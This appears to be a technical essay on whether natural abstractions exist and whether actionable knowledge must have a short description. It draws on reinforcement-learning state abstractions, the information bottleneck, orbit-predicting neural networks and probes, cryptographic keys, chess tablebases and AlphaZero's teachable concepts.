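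Soto wasn't satisfied, because knowing the pressure doesn't help anyone find the particle. Any given molecule in the jug of air has a 50% chance of being in the left half, whatever the pressure. Soto and Wentworth are both right, because they expect different things of a summary. Wentworth's three numbers are sufficient, in that nothing else the agent can measure would improve its prediction. But the pressure isn't necessary, as Soto points out, since the agent could ignore it and predict just as well, so information about the pressure is natural but has no value for this agent.

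Wentworth's best point was that agents can't freely choose which large-scale properties to track, because their instruments have limited precision and collisions soon magnify any error in the starting positions. An agent may ignore the pressure because of its goal, but it won't have another summary that predicts the particle's position any better. This weakens the argument from premise 4, because nobody can predict many of the distinctions that a goal could depend on, even with a better vocabulary.

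Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer. Agents with different sensors start from different observations, so they may arrive at different summaries. The abstractions may also depend on the agent's goal, if a summary only has to cover the one variable the agent cares about. Wentworth agreed with all of this.

Soto then asked why this didn't worry Wentworth, who hopes to use natural abstractions to find the concepts inside an AI system and redirect the system toward a better goal. By the time anyone looked, the system might have developed a goal about some arrangement of molecules and changed its concepts to suit that goal. Wentworth answered by imagining a game in which the players don't find out how to win until late in the game. Until then, it makes sense to gather resources and information and to build general-purpose tools, which requires learning many abstractions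 and being able to pick up new ones when needed. He thinks people have this kind of general intelligence, and that any AI system dangerous enough to worry about will have it too. So even if the system cared about molecules, people could probably understand the concept once they paid attention to it.

Soto found this reasonable but wanted more quantitative arguments. He also considered defining a natural abstraction as a summary that is good on average over most observers and goals, but noted that this definition would be of little use if observers differed a lot. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives some reason to be cautious about how easily people pick up new concepts, since they needed years of study to understand honeybee dances, which convey little more than the direction and distance of food.

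In a comment on that post, Wentworth said that one of the clearest ways to falsify the natural abstraction hypothesis would be to find that systems with different goals and constraints failed to converge. This applies only if their goals reward general abilities and the systems have acquired them. Neither the pixel players nor an ordinary robot vacuum meets this condition.

### One summary, of which each learner takes a part

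Earlier discussions of the hypothesis suggested a way to reconcile the two sides. On this view, the world determines one full summary of a system, unique except for the choice of labels, and each learner acquires the part that suits its sensors and aims. Someone afraid that the jug will burst needs to know the pressure, while someone about to pick it up needs to know the temperature. Both concepts belong to the same full summary. Wentworth similarly expects weaker agents to use some subset of a fixed, discrete set of natural abstractions.

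On this view, an agent's goals determine which terms it uses from the vocabulary but don't add new ones. If so, premise 3 doesn't count against the proposal. The view can also explain why sensors matter less as agents become more capable. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but these became useful concepts once people could build instruments to detect them.

The reconciliation is less convincing when an agent has too little memory to store everything it needs. Someone can copy a whole file without knowing what it is for, but with room for only a tenth of it, they have to decide what to lose. Suppose an agent can keep only one number about the jug, and wants to predict both whether the jug will burst and whether it will burn somebody. The best number may be a mixture of pressure and temperature, with weights that depend on how bad each outcome would be. This would bring back the continuous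 range of summaries, like ω^α T^β for the gear, that the hypothesis was supposed to rule out.

### Three ways to group the same states

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to obtain rewards, makes the dependence on goals exact. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A state abstraction groups states and lets the agent treat each group as a single state. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that one can define a type of abstraction by a condition that any two states must meet to share a group.

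In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman compared five such types. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same researchers, also describes them. Three of the five are relevant here.

- A model-preserving grouping keeps the whole dynamics and the rewards. Two states share a group only if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group. This is also known as bisimulation, and *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces the name to the idea that equivalent processes can simulate each other.
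- A value-preserving grouping keeps the optimal action values. The value Q*(s,a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. States s₁ and s₂ share a group only if Q*(s₁,a) = Q*(s₂,a) for every action a.
- An action-preserving grouping keeps only the optimal action, so two states can share a group whenever the best thing to do is the same in both.

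Suppose a robot vacuum is crossing a floor of four tiles, two in the west and two in the east. It can move east or switch between the northern and southern rows, which loses it 1 point. Moving east from a western tile uses power, and moving east from an eastern tile takes the vacuum to a charger and ends the task. The northern charger is better. A lamp on the wall is on or off at random after each move and has no effect.

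| Tile | Points for moving east | Value of moving east | Value of switching rows | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest | −2 | 3 | 2 | move east |
| Southwest | −1 | 3 | 2 | move east |
| Northeast | 5 | 5 | 3 | move east |
| Southeast | 2 | 2 | 4 | switch rows |

For example, moving east from the southwest tile loses 1 point and leads to the southeast tile, which is worth 4 because the vacuum can switch rows there and use the better charger. The total for the move is 3.

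With the lamp, there are eight states. The coarsest model-preserving grouping ignores the lamp and has four groups, one for each tile. The value-preserving grouping has three, because it also merges the two western tiles, where each action has the same value. The action-preserving grouping has two, the southeast tile and everything else. If all labels within a grouping use the same number of bits, naming the state takes 3 bits, while naming its group takes 2 bits in the first grouping, about 1.58 in the second and 1 in the third. The length of description needed for the vacuum's situation therefore depends on what the description has to preserve.

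The shortest of these descriptions can lead to bad plans. Suppose the vacuum knows only the two groups and their average behavior, with the three tiles in the larger group equally likely. It then calculates that being in the larger group is worth 2 points, so switching rows from the southeast tile seems to be worth only 1. The vacuum therefore chooses the southern charger and gets 2 points instead of 4. According to Walsh and colleagues, planning with a model-preserving or value-preserving grouping always leads to an optimal policy, but planning with an action-preserving one may not. An action-preserving grouping is enough for an agent that already knows what to do in each group, but may not be enough for one that still has to work this out.

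In one example, a grid world has a position, a color and a counter. The penalty for increasing the color grows as the color gets higher, so a grouping that preserves the value of every action must include the color, even though no good plan ever changes it. A grouping that preserves only the best action and its value needs just the position, and one that preserves only the best action needs just the column. Coarse groupings can make a large practical difference. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) uses a value-preserving grouping for robots that handle objects, and without one the system quickly ran out of memory.

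Even the model-preserving grouping depends on the goal, because it has to preserve the rewards. If the vacuum got an extra point for reaching a charger while the lamp was on, the lamp would matter on both eastern tiles and there would be six groups instead of four. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) acknowledges that its own method has this limitation. The method learns to ignore whatever doesn't affect one particular reward, but information that is irrelevant to one task may be essential to another, so the agent has to learn a new representation when the reward changes. The paper notes that the DreamerV4 system instead learns from unlabeled video without any particular task, but needs much larger models and datasets.

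If we dropped the rewards and preserved only the dynamics, we could merge all eight states into a single group, because every action would lead from that group back to itself with certainty (provided we merge the exit too). So we have to specify some distinctions that matter before we can use the dynamics to find others.

### Changing the target

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, make the choice of what matters explicit. They start with a signal X and a target Y, and look for a summary Z of the signal that is as brief as possible but still informative about the target. They do this by minimizing

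I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term is the number of bits the summary keeps about the signal, and β is the most bits about the signal that an agent would keep to gain one bit about the target. When β is zero, the best summary is empty.

Speech is one of their examples. If the target is a transcript, the summary should keep the words, but if the target is the speaker's identity, it should keep the features of the voice. To put numbers on this, suppose a recording contains one of four equally likely words, one of two equally likely speakers, and 10 bits of background noise, all independent of one another. With β = 5, the objective has these values, and lower is better:

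| What the summary keeps | Target is the word | Target is the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The word | −8 | 2 |
| The speaker | 1 | −4 |
| The whole recording | 3 | 8 |

The best summary for one target is useless for the other, and the two summaries share no information. Both are much shorter than the 13-bit recording. An agent that wanted to know both the word and the speaker would keep 3 bits and still drop the noise.

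Natural latents fit this scheme. Suppose there is an exact natural latent between two parts of the world, X and Y. Each bit of a summary of X provides at most one bit about Y, and the natural latent achieves this rate while capturing everything that X reveals about Y. It therefore minimizes the objective for any β above 1. So natural latents also have a target, Y, which is defined without reference to anyone's wishes. But the natural latent leaves out anything about X that has no trace in Y, such as the current position of one molecule in the jug, even if an agent wants to know it.

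### Blue, justice and money

People's concepts differ a lot, which is puzzling if every learner takes them from the same full summary. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* thought the strong form of the hypothesis was pretty much false, because abstractions differ between languages, cultures and even academic fields, although all humans have nearly identical brains. The commenter gave the color blue as one example.

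Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and some languages have one word for both green and blue. The spectrum has no gaps to fix the boundaries between colors, so color is a hard case for the claim that natural abstractions are discrete. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* says that distance is a natural abstraction but the meter isn't, because other cultures have used yards and cubits. Similarly, the boundaries of "blue" may be a convention while the similarities between colors are not. This is only a small problem for the proposal, since a Russian speaker who hears that a car is blue can find out which blue by asking one yes-or-no question, whose answer provides at most 1 bit.

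Which colors look alike depends on the observer's eyes. A screen can mix red and green light to make a yellow that looks the same to most people as yellow light of a single wavelength, but an animal with different receptors might easily tell the two apart. An agent with a black-and-white camera wouldn't have the concept of color, at least until it built a better instrument.

With justice, people disagree about much more than where to put a boundary. If three people earn $90 together, one might think it fair to give each of them $30, another to divide it by hours worked, and another to give the most to whoever needs it most. Part of the concept may be natural in Wentworth's sense, because agents who deal with each other repeatedly often do well to return favors and punish cheating. But ideas of fairness probably also depend on social instincts with a long and particular evolutionary history.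 A learner that knew everything about the work and the money would still have to learn from the people which division they would call just.

Money shows that a concept can become natural because others use it. The day after a central bank withdraws a banknote, no shop will take it, though its paper and ink may be the same. The commenter who compared distance with the meter suggests putting both pixel players on the same board. Each would then have to learn the other's concepts to predict the pixels, even though those concepts don't appear in its own goal. Similarly, an agent that doesn't want money still needs to know about prices to predict which factories will close. Money is therefore a natural abstraction for almost anyone who deals with people who trade, and this depends more on other agents' goals than on the observer's own.

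### Agents with many goals

Each new goal can add to the distinctions an agent has to keep. Walsh and colleagues propose an algorithm that solves several tasks, checks which features matter in each, and keeps every feature that mattered in at least one for use in new tasks. A vacuum trained both with and without the reward for the lamp would keep track of the lamp in later tasks.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result about how goals constrain an agent's model of the world. Let v be an estimate of how good each state is. A planner improves it by computing

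T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s,A) + γ v(S′) ],

where the policy π chooses the action A, r is the reward, S′ is the next state, and γ determines how much later rewards count. For a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, two models are value equivalent if they always produce the same result. Adding policies or functions can only reduce the number of models that are equivalent to the true one, and with enough of them, only the true model is left.

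In a world with four states and two actions, the transition probabilities contain 24 free numbers. Suppose the rewards are known and the planner has to evaluate two independent policies. Grimm and colleagues' theorem then implies that at most 16 of these numbers remain free with two independent value functions, at most 8 with three, and none with four. A new goal usually brings a new value function, so an agent with more varied goals has less freedom in how it models the world. An agent with only one goal can often use a simpler model that is quite different from the truth.

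This supports a level of description that doesn't depend on any particular goal, but that level is the complete model, which distinguishes every state. An agent arrives at natural abstractions only if its many goals also concern things that are distant or far in the future, which it can predict only through a few quantities such as pressure and temperature. Wentworth's player, who doesn't yet know how to win, is in roughly this position. A vacuum that has only ever had one reward isn't, and it might divide the floor into the southeast tile and everything else. An inspector looking for a map of four tiles would then not find one.

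## Does a short description make knowledge actionable?

Even if an inspector finds a short description in natural terms, the machine may be able to do very little with it. Flint's carving of the moon is a simple example. Suppose the carver watched the moon for 30 nights and used 8 bits a night to record its place among the stars. Eight bits distinguish 256 directions, about 1.4 degrees apart, which is precise enough for a moon that moves about 13 degrees a day. The record takes 30 × 8 = 240 bits. A mechanics textbook with 500 pages, 2,000 characters a page and 8 bits a character takes 8 million bits, over 33,000 times as many.

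The carving's owner can estimate where the moon will be next month and plan a journey by moonlight, because the moon returns to the same stars after about 27 days. With a few observations of the moon, the textbook's owner can predict its path too, and can also aim a cannon, explain the tides and work out how fast a cart can safely take a bend.

Strictly speaking, the proposal is consistent with this comparison, because the carving is both succinct and actionable for someone who only wants to know about the moon. But duck_master wanted simplicity to explain why some information is ready for use, and ranking these two objects by simplicity puts them in the wrong order.

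### Counting bits per question

The defender's best reply is to divide the length of a description by the number of questions it can be used to answer. This would also address a question Flint asked another commenter in the same discussion. He said that a random string and a string describing the fundamental laws of physics would both have high Kolmogorov complexity, and asked what about the second gives power to whoever receives it. On the defender's view, the laws can be used to answer questions about almost everything, while the random string is useful only for questions about its own digits.

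We can test this reply on several bodies that orbit the same center on fixed ellipses, by asking where each one is each night. A table needs 8 bits per answer. Using the law of gravity instead requires a program that calculates the paths, which might take 250 characters, or 2,000 bits, and the starting position and velocity of each body. Four 20-bit numbers per body are precise enough to match the table for over ten years. For n bodies and T nights, the table takes 8nT bits, and the law with its starting states takes 2,000 + 80n bits.

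| Bodies | Nights | Table | Law and starting states | Law, per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 240 bits | 2,080 bits | 69 bits |
| 1 | 260 | 2,080 bits | 2,080 bits | 8 bits |
| 1 | 3,650 | 29,200 bits | 2,080 bits | 0.6 bits |
| 13 | 30 | 3,120 bits | 3,040 bits | 7.8 bits |
| 308 | 30 | 73,920 bits | 26,640 bits | 2.9 bits |

The law overtakes the table after 260 nights for one body, or at 13 bodies over 30 nights. The last row uses the number of asteroids in *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026), which fitted a single inverse-square law to 246 of them. For 31 others not used in the fit, this law gave the accelerations toward the sun nearly as accurately as a separate fit for each orbit.

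So whether the law is shorter than the carving depends on which questions we ask. If we ask only about one moon, the carver can add a 20-bit instruction for when to start again from the first night. The resulting 260 bits work for as long as the orbit keeps its shape, and the law is never shorter. If we ask about more bodies, each with an orbit of about a month, the law becomes shorter than the repeating tables only once there are 12 bodies.

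Even then, the alternative to Newton's law may be another short law. Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and a program that traces ellipses is about as long as one that calculates forces. To show that Newton's law is more useful than Kepler's, we therefore have to ask about things other than orbits, such as cannons and tides. Chris_Leong, the commenter Flint had asked, suggested awarding points for the facts that a description yields, with more points for important ones, but he saw that this left open how to assign the points.

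Like condensation, counting bits per question also ignores the labor of answering, which the carving saves its owner.

### A network that predicts orbits

A machine might likewise predict orbits without learning the laws behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each. They represented each system as a sequence of positions, a week or six months apart, and rounded every coordinate to one of 7,000 values. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

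The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had never seen. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that each planet would stay where it was, and a hundred steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues devised an inductive-bias probe to test whether the network had also acquired Newtonian mechanics. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalizations over others when the data permits many. In Newtonian mechanics, the positions, velocities and masses at one moment determine what happens next, so a learner that relied on mechanics should generalize according to this state. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each labeling 100 examples with a different simple function of the state, and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of the network on each one.

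Let m_D(x) be the answer to input x from the copy trained on dataset D. For any two inputs, the probe calculates

I(xᵢ,xⱼ) = −E_D[ (m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ))² ],

which is close to zero if the copies nearly always give both inputs the same answer. Vafa and colleagues compared this with the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. The two differed greatly. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

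They also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our own solar system, using 1% of the true forces as training data. Its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions of the strength of the force. The correct formula is m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. They repeated the search on five samples of the predictions, which they called galaxies:

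| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas don't even contain the distance. They are probably not laws the network computes, since this kind of search returns something strange whenever the predictions follow no simple formula. But the same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

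A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so no learner could work it out from the positions. To make the test fair, Vafa and colleagues included the forces at two points of each test orbit in the training data, which left only the distance to account for. The model did no better on a version with two bodies of similar mass, which led to the formula m₁/eʳ.

### Kepler's knowledge and Newton's

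Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network relied on a collection of rules of thumb. If so, the network had no succinct knowledge of orbits, and the experiment would not count against the claim that succinct knowledge is actionable. A follow-up is a better test because it found two kinds of succinct knowledge.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the rounding. The network started with a separate random code for each of the 7,000 values, so it had to learn from the data which values were close together. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks exact coordinates, added noise during training to make them more robust, and varied how many past positions the networks received as input.

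With 100 past positions, the network represented the orbit as an ellipse. A linear formula could read the ellipse's dimensions and orientation from its internal activations with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With two positions, which is all that Newton's laws require, the results were reversed. The force was readable with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. (These networks had an easier task than Vafa's, because every planet orbited the same fixed star and the masses in Newton's law never varied.)

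Both kinds of knowledge have short descriptions in standard terms, but they are useful for different things. The network with the ellipse made better long-range forecasts, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise. But one can't work out the force on a planet from the shape of its orbit without knowing some mechanics. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes another network, whose internal frequencies f closely follow Kepler's third law, f ∝ a^(−3/2), where a is the size of the orbit (the fitted exponent was −1.4991). A physicist who knows that the acceleration on a circular orbit is proportional to af² can substitute Kepler's law and get a⁻², the inverse-square law. Someone who has never studied mechanics could know the same short law but be unable to derive this from it.

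A short law can also fit every observation and still fail on a new task. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) compares gravity with a force that grows in proportion to distance, like that of a spring. With suitable constants, both produce exactly the same circular orbit at distance 1, so no record of that orbit, however long, shows which law is correct. Each law takes one line to write, but they give different results for a body released from rest at distance 2. After about a sixth of the circular orbit's period, the body will have fallen to distance 1.08 under the spring law, but only to 1.87 under gravity.

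More varied tasks would favor Newton's laws over curve fitting. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the paper, Liu notes that people can predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations, and that several models of the world may do equally well when there is only one task. Curve fitting works for planets but fails for chaotic motion, whereas Newton's laws cover both.

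### Did the test destroy what it was looking for?

Another reply to Vafa and colleagues is that fine-tuning erased the physics the network had learned. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged. They used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's readings correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with only 0.05 for the network's own predictions after full fine-tuning.

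They found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's representation of speed and distance but not of mass. They attributed this to the fine-tuning data, which had too little variety to preserve what the network had learned because every star had the same mass.

A probe can do some of the calculation itself, because it learns from examples of the correct answer. To check for this, Internò and colleagues applied a linear probe directly to the positions, and it reached a correlation of only 0.45. So the network had done much of the calculation. But the result was not quite Newton's law, since the formula fitted to the probe's readings contained a 1/r² term plus a remainder that depended on the distance and the star's mass.

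The two results are compatible. Vafa and colleagues tested how well the network could learn a new task from a few examples, while Internò and colleagues tested what someone could read from the network before changing it. The information about forces was actionable for a person with a suitable probe, but the network couldn't use it when learning the new task by ordinary fine-tuning.

Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each received a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at 10 of them, without being told that these 10 numbers were forces. Most of their guesses for the other times were poor, although the models had certainly seen Newton's law in training. A more recent model, Claude Opus 4.7, did better in a different kind of test. In an example from *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), it had 16 rounds of experiments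 in a simulated two-dimensional world and correctly found that gravity there weakens as 1/r instead of 1/r². This doesn't show that it would pass the earlier test, since it could choose its own experiments.

### A short description that takes too long to use

In the remaining cases, the description is short and correct, but the agent can't act on it. In the first case, a number N is the product of two random 1,024-bit primes. For anyone who has N, "the smaller prime factor of N" is a very short description that fits exactly one number, and few concepts are more widely shared than multiplication. But with the best published methods, ordinary computers would need far longer than a human lifetime to find that factor. Many encryption systems rely on this difficulty.

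Suppose an eavesdropper has N and could read someone's messages if she knew its factors. The short description is useless to her. If she had all 1,024 bits of p written out, she could find q with a single division, so here the longer description is actionable.

Chloe Thompson, another commenter on Flint's post, had proposed measuring the knowledge of a fact x in an object r as K(x) − K(x|r), the number of bits that r saves in describing x. This measure fails here because it implies that a sheet of paper with N on it contains nearly as much knowledge of p as a sheet with p on it. Thompson soon noticed the problem herself and said that she had confused the length of a program with its running time.

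The claim needs a bound on computation, so that a description counts only if the agent can decode it in the time available. This rules out "the smaller prime factor of N". Don Coppersmith showed in the 1990s that the first half of p's bits is enough to calculate the rest quickly, so a description that counts can still be shorter than p itself. But the eavesdropper has little reason to prefer the shorter one. If she has an afternoon to work, the 512 bits of that first half, all 1,024 bits of p, and a long letter that ends with p are equally useful to her. **Once she can decode a description in time, its length matters only if she is short of memory or reading time**, which are also limits on computation.

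### A fact about a distant galaxy

Suppose an astronomer learns that a certain star exploded in a galaxy two billion light-years away. This fact takes one bit to describe in terms any astronomer would understand, and she needs no computation to decode it. She may care about it a great deal, perhaps because she hopes that nobody lived nearby. But nothing she does can affect that galaxy for at least two billion years.

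The formula for the value of information shows why caring isn't enough. Let her utility be f(a) + g(s), where f depends only on her action and g only on what happened to the star. Whatever report y she receives, the best action is the one that maximizes f, so

E_y[ max_a E[f(a) + g(s) | y] ] − max_a E[f(a) + g(s)] = 0.

The report can't change what she should do, though it may change how she feels. Her lack of influence over the star doesn't fully explain this. She can't influence the weather either, but a forecast of rain is useful to her because it makes an umbrella worth carrying.

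Being natural doesn't make the fact of the explosion actionable. The fact is natural because information about the explosion has lasted over a distance that took two billion years to cross. But natural abstractions are about what one part of the world reveals about another, and mutual information is the same in both directions even when influence runs only one way, as it does from the star to the astronomer.

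In this case, the claim doesn't specify a range of tasks. The fact is actionable if the tasks include writing a paper about exploding stars or settling a bet with a colleague, but it is worthless if they include only daily life, and making it shorter would not help. Once we have stated the tasks, then, the succinctness of a single fact doesn't affect whether it is actionable.

A short description can help an agent that doesn't yet know which tasks it will face. Suppose a navigator has room for 10,000 bits and may have to find any of 100 bodies on any of the next 30 nights. A table of their positions would need 24,000 bits, but the law of motion and all the starting states just fit. An agent with unlimited memory could store both the table and the law.

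### Knowledge in the wrong place

Finally, imagine a robot vacuum with two computers. One handles voice commands and has learned that the owner leaves for work at 8:30. The other decides when to clean and would do better with this information, because the owner hates the noise. The two computers aren't connected, so the vacuum still starts cleaning at 8:00, even though the description is short, easy to decode and relevant to the task.

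Thompson considered a similar case, a map locked in a safe. She left physical obstacles out of her definition because a map at the bottom of the ocean still seems to contain knowledge. That is reasonable for knowledge in general, but the claim is about actionable knowledge, so it needs a third condition, access.

With this condition, the answer depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. The departure time is actionable for the computer that handles voice commands, if that computer can act on it, but not for the one that plans the cleaning. An inspector should also consider how easily that could change. A software update might connect the two computers, or a more capable machine might find a way to connect them itself.

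Inside a single neural network, the separation is usually less complete. A linear probe could recover information about forces from the orbit network, but that information did not guide the network's answers after fine-tuning. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained networks to predict the motion of pendulums and springs from two images. In one version, the network calculated each step of the motion from an energy function it had learned. Over 20 seconds, its typical error in the angle of a simple pendulum was 0.22 radians, compared with 0.88 for a network without this structure. Some of the improvement may be due to extra training data, since only the first network learned from examples of the correct acceleration. They also found that better readings of a physical quantity, or better estimates of acceleration, didn't automatically lead to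 better long-range predictions; the information also has to take part in producing the behavior.

Together, the three conditions come close to the working definition of actionable knowledge. A description that the agent can reach, decode in time and use to choose better is actionable even if it is very long. But when the connection is slow, a long description may not arrive in time. Suppose a cable between the vacuum's computers carries 100 bits a second and the planner has 10 seconds to decide. At most 1,000 bits can get through. A departure time, to the minute, takes 11 bits, so it would arrive in time, and so would the moon carving. A single page would take 160 seconds, and the textbook would take about 22 hours.

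## Must actionable knowledge have a short description?

The other half of the proposal, "actionable implies succinct", is false if an agent can act on something that has no short description in natural terms. Random data is the obvious place to look for a counterexample.

### The key to this lock

Suppose a robot vacuum has stored the 128-bit key to an electronic lock, and the manufacturer chose each bit by flipping a coin. A vocabulary chosen before the flips is very unlikely to shorten the key by more than a few bits, but the vacuum can immediately use the key to open the door.

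A 128-bit key is short, as a defender of the proposal can point out. It takes about as many bits to pick nine terms from a dictionary of 20,000. But random data can be useful at any length. Two embassies that share a one-time pad of a billion random bytes can exchange a billion bytes of secret messages. The pad is a thousand times as long as the mechanics textbook, and every bit of it is useful. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that no shorter key would keep that many bytes perfectly secret.

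A better reply is that the key does have a short description, namely "the key to this lock". This fits exactly one string, and everyone knows what keys and locks are. But someone who has only the description and the lock must try the keys one by one. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them, so even at a billion billion tries a second, it would take about ten trillion years to go through them all. We excluded "the smaller prime factor of N" for the same reason. If a description counts only when the agent can decode it in time, long random keys are actionable without being succinct. If every description counts, the factors of N are succinct without being actionable. **No single rule about decoding time saves both halves of the proposal.**

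The phrase is still useful to an inspector, because it explains what the string is for and he can check it in a second by trying the lock. But if the proposal required only a short label for what the knowledge does, it would be too easy to satisfy, since "whatever is on this memory chip" is a short label for any knowledge. The inspector would also have to discover the right label. With a random string, he could do this only by watching how the machine uses it or by trying it on locks, because he couldn't tell from the bits alone that they open a door.

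### A table that plays perfectly

An endgame tablebase gives the result of every chess position with few pieces, along with enough information to find a best move. The widely used Syzygy tables cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. They take up about 18.4 terabytes, or 1.5 × 10¹⁴ bits. There are about 424 trillion positions with exactly seven pieces. A computer that looks up its moves in these tables never throws away a win or a draw.

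A short program can generate these enormous tables. It lists all the positions and marks every checkmate as lost for the side to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. It repeats this step until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Including the rules of chess, the program might take 10,000 characters, or 80,000 bits, so the tables would be nearly two billion times as long.

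Whether the tablebase is a counterexample therefore depends on how we measure length:

| Measure | Length | Succinct? |
|---|---|---|
| The tables as stored | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ bits | no |
| The shortest program, with unlimited time | at most about 80,000 bits | yes |
| The shortest program that finds a perfect move within a minute | unknown, but nobody has found a short one | probably not |
| What a computer has to read to look up one position | one small block of a table | yes |

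The tables have low Kolmogorov complexity but great logical depth. A player without the tables can't wait months during a game for them to be computed, so the third measure is the relevant one for that player. By that measure, the tablebase is probably actionable without being succinct.

The weaker claim that a short description provides most of the benefit still stands. When it is White's turn, White's king and rook nearly always beat a lone king, and that one sentence covers many positions. But harder endings have more exceptions. In one seven-piece ending, the stronger side needs 549 moves to force checkmate against the best defense, and chess writers who have studied such lines can't find a plan in most of the moves.

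### Skills that nobody can put into words

Most people who can ride a bicycle can't explain how they stay upright. The philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out that, for a given angle of lean, the rider has to follow a curve whose radius grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed makes the radius four times as large. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't help a beginner.

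This shows that people can have a skill without being able to describe it, but the skill may still have a short description. A controller can keep a moving bicycle upright by measuring how far the bicycle is leaning and how fast the lean is changing, then steering into the fall. The controller needs only a few numbers, and lean and speed are very natural concepts.

The AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* gives an even simpler case. *E. coli*, a bacterium with about 4,400 genes, swims toward sugar even though its measurements of the sugar are very noisy at such a small scale. It compares the concentration over time. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium keeps swimming, and if the concentration is falling, the bacterium tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Two sentences are enough to describe this skill, even though the bacterium can't put it into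 words.

Recognizing a face is a harder case, because the best programs for it are neural networks with millions of learned numbers. A much shorter program may exist that nobody has found, and Chaitin's theorem makes this very difficult to rule out. Skills like this therefore neither support nor refute the claim.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. It never saw a human game, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that many of its internal representations correspond to human chess concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for knowledge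 that AlphaZero has and people lack.

They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with inferior ones from its search. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations after t moves of the chosen continuation, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of an inferior one. They represented a concept as a vector v that solves

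min ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t.

The concept is thus more strongly present throughout the better continuation. The researchers reversed the inequality for concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, favors vectors in which most entries are zero. As a check, they used labeled examples to find vectors for concepts that people already have. In one late layer, the inequalities held for 99% of new examples of concepts about which pieces are on the board, and for 92% of new examples of a set of strategic themes.

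This produced many vectors, which they filtered in two ways. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained this student on some of the examples and tested it on others. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

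To test for novelty, the researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. In one late layer, the activations for AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The researchers kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better than the same number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the earlier filter, leaving about 17 in every 1,000 of the original concepts.

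Four grandmasters (Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) then each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, then tried new puzzles that involved the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
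| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

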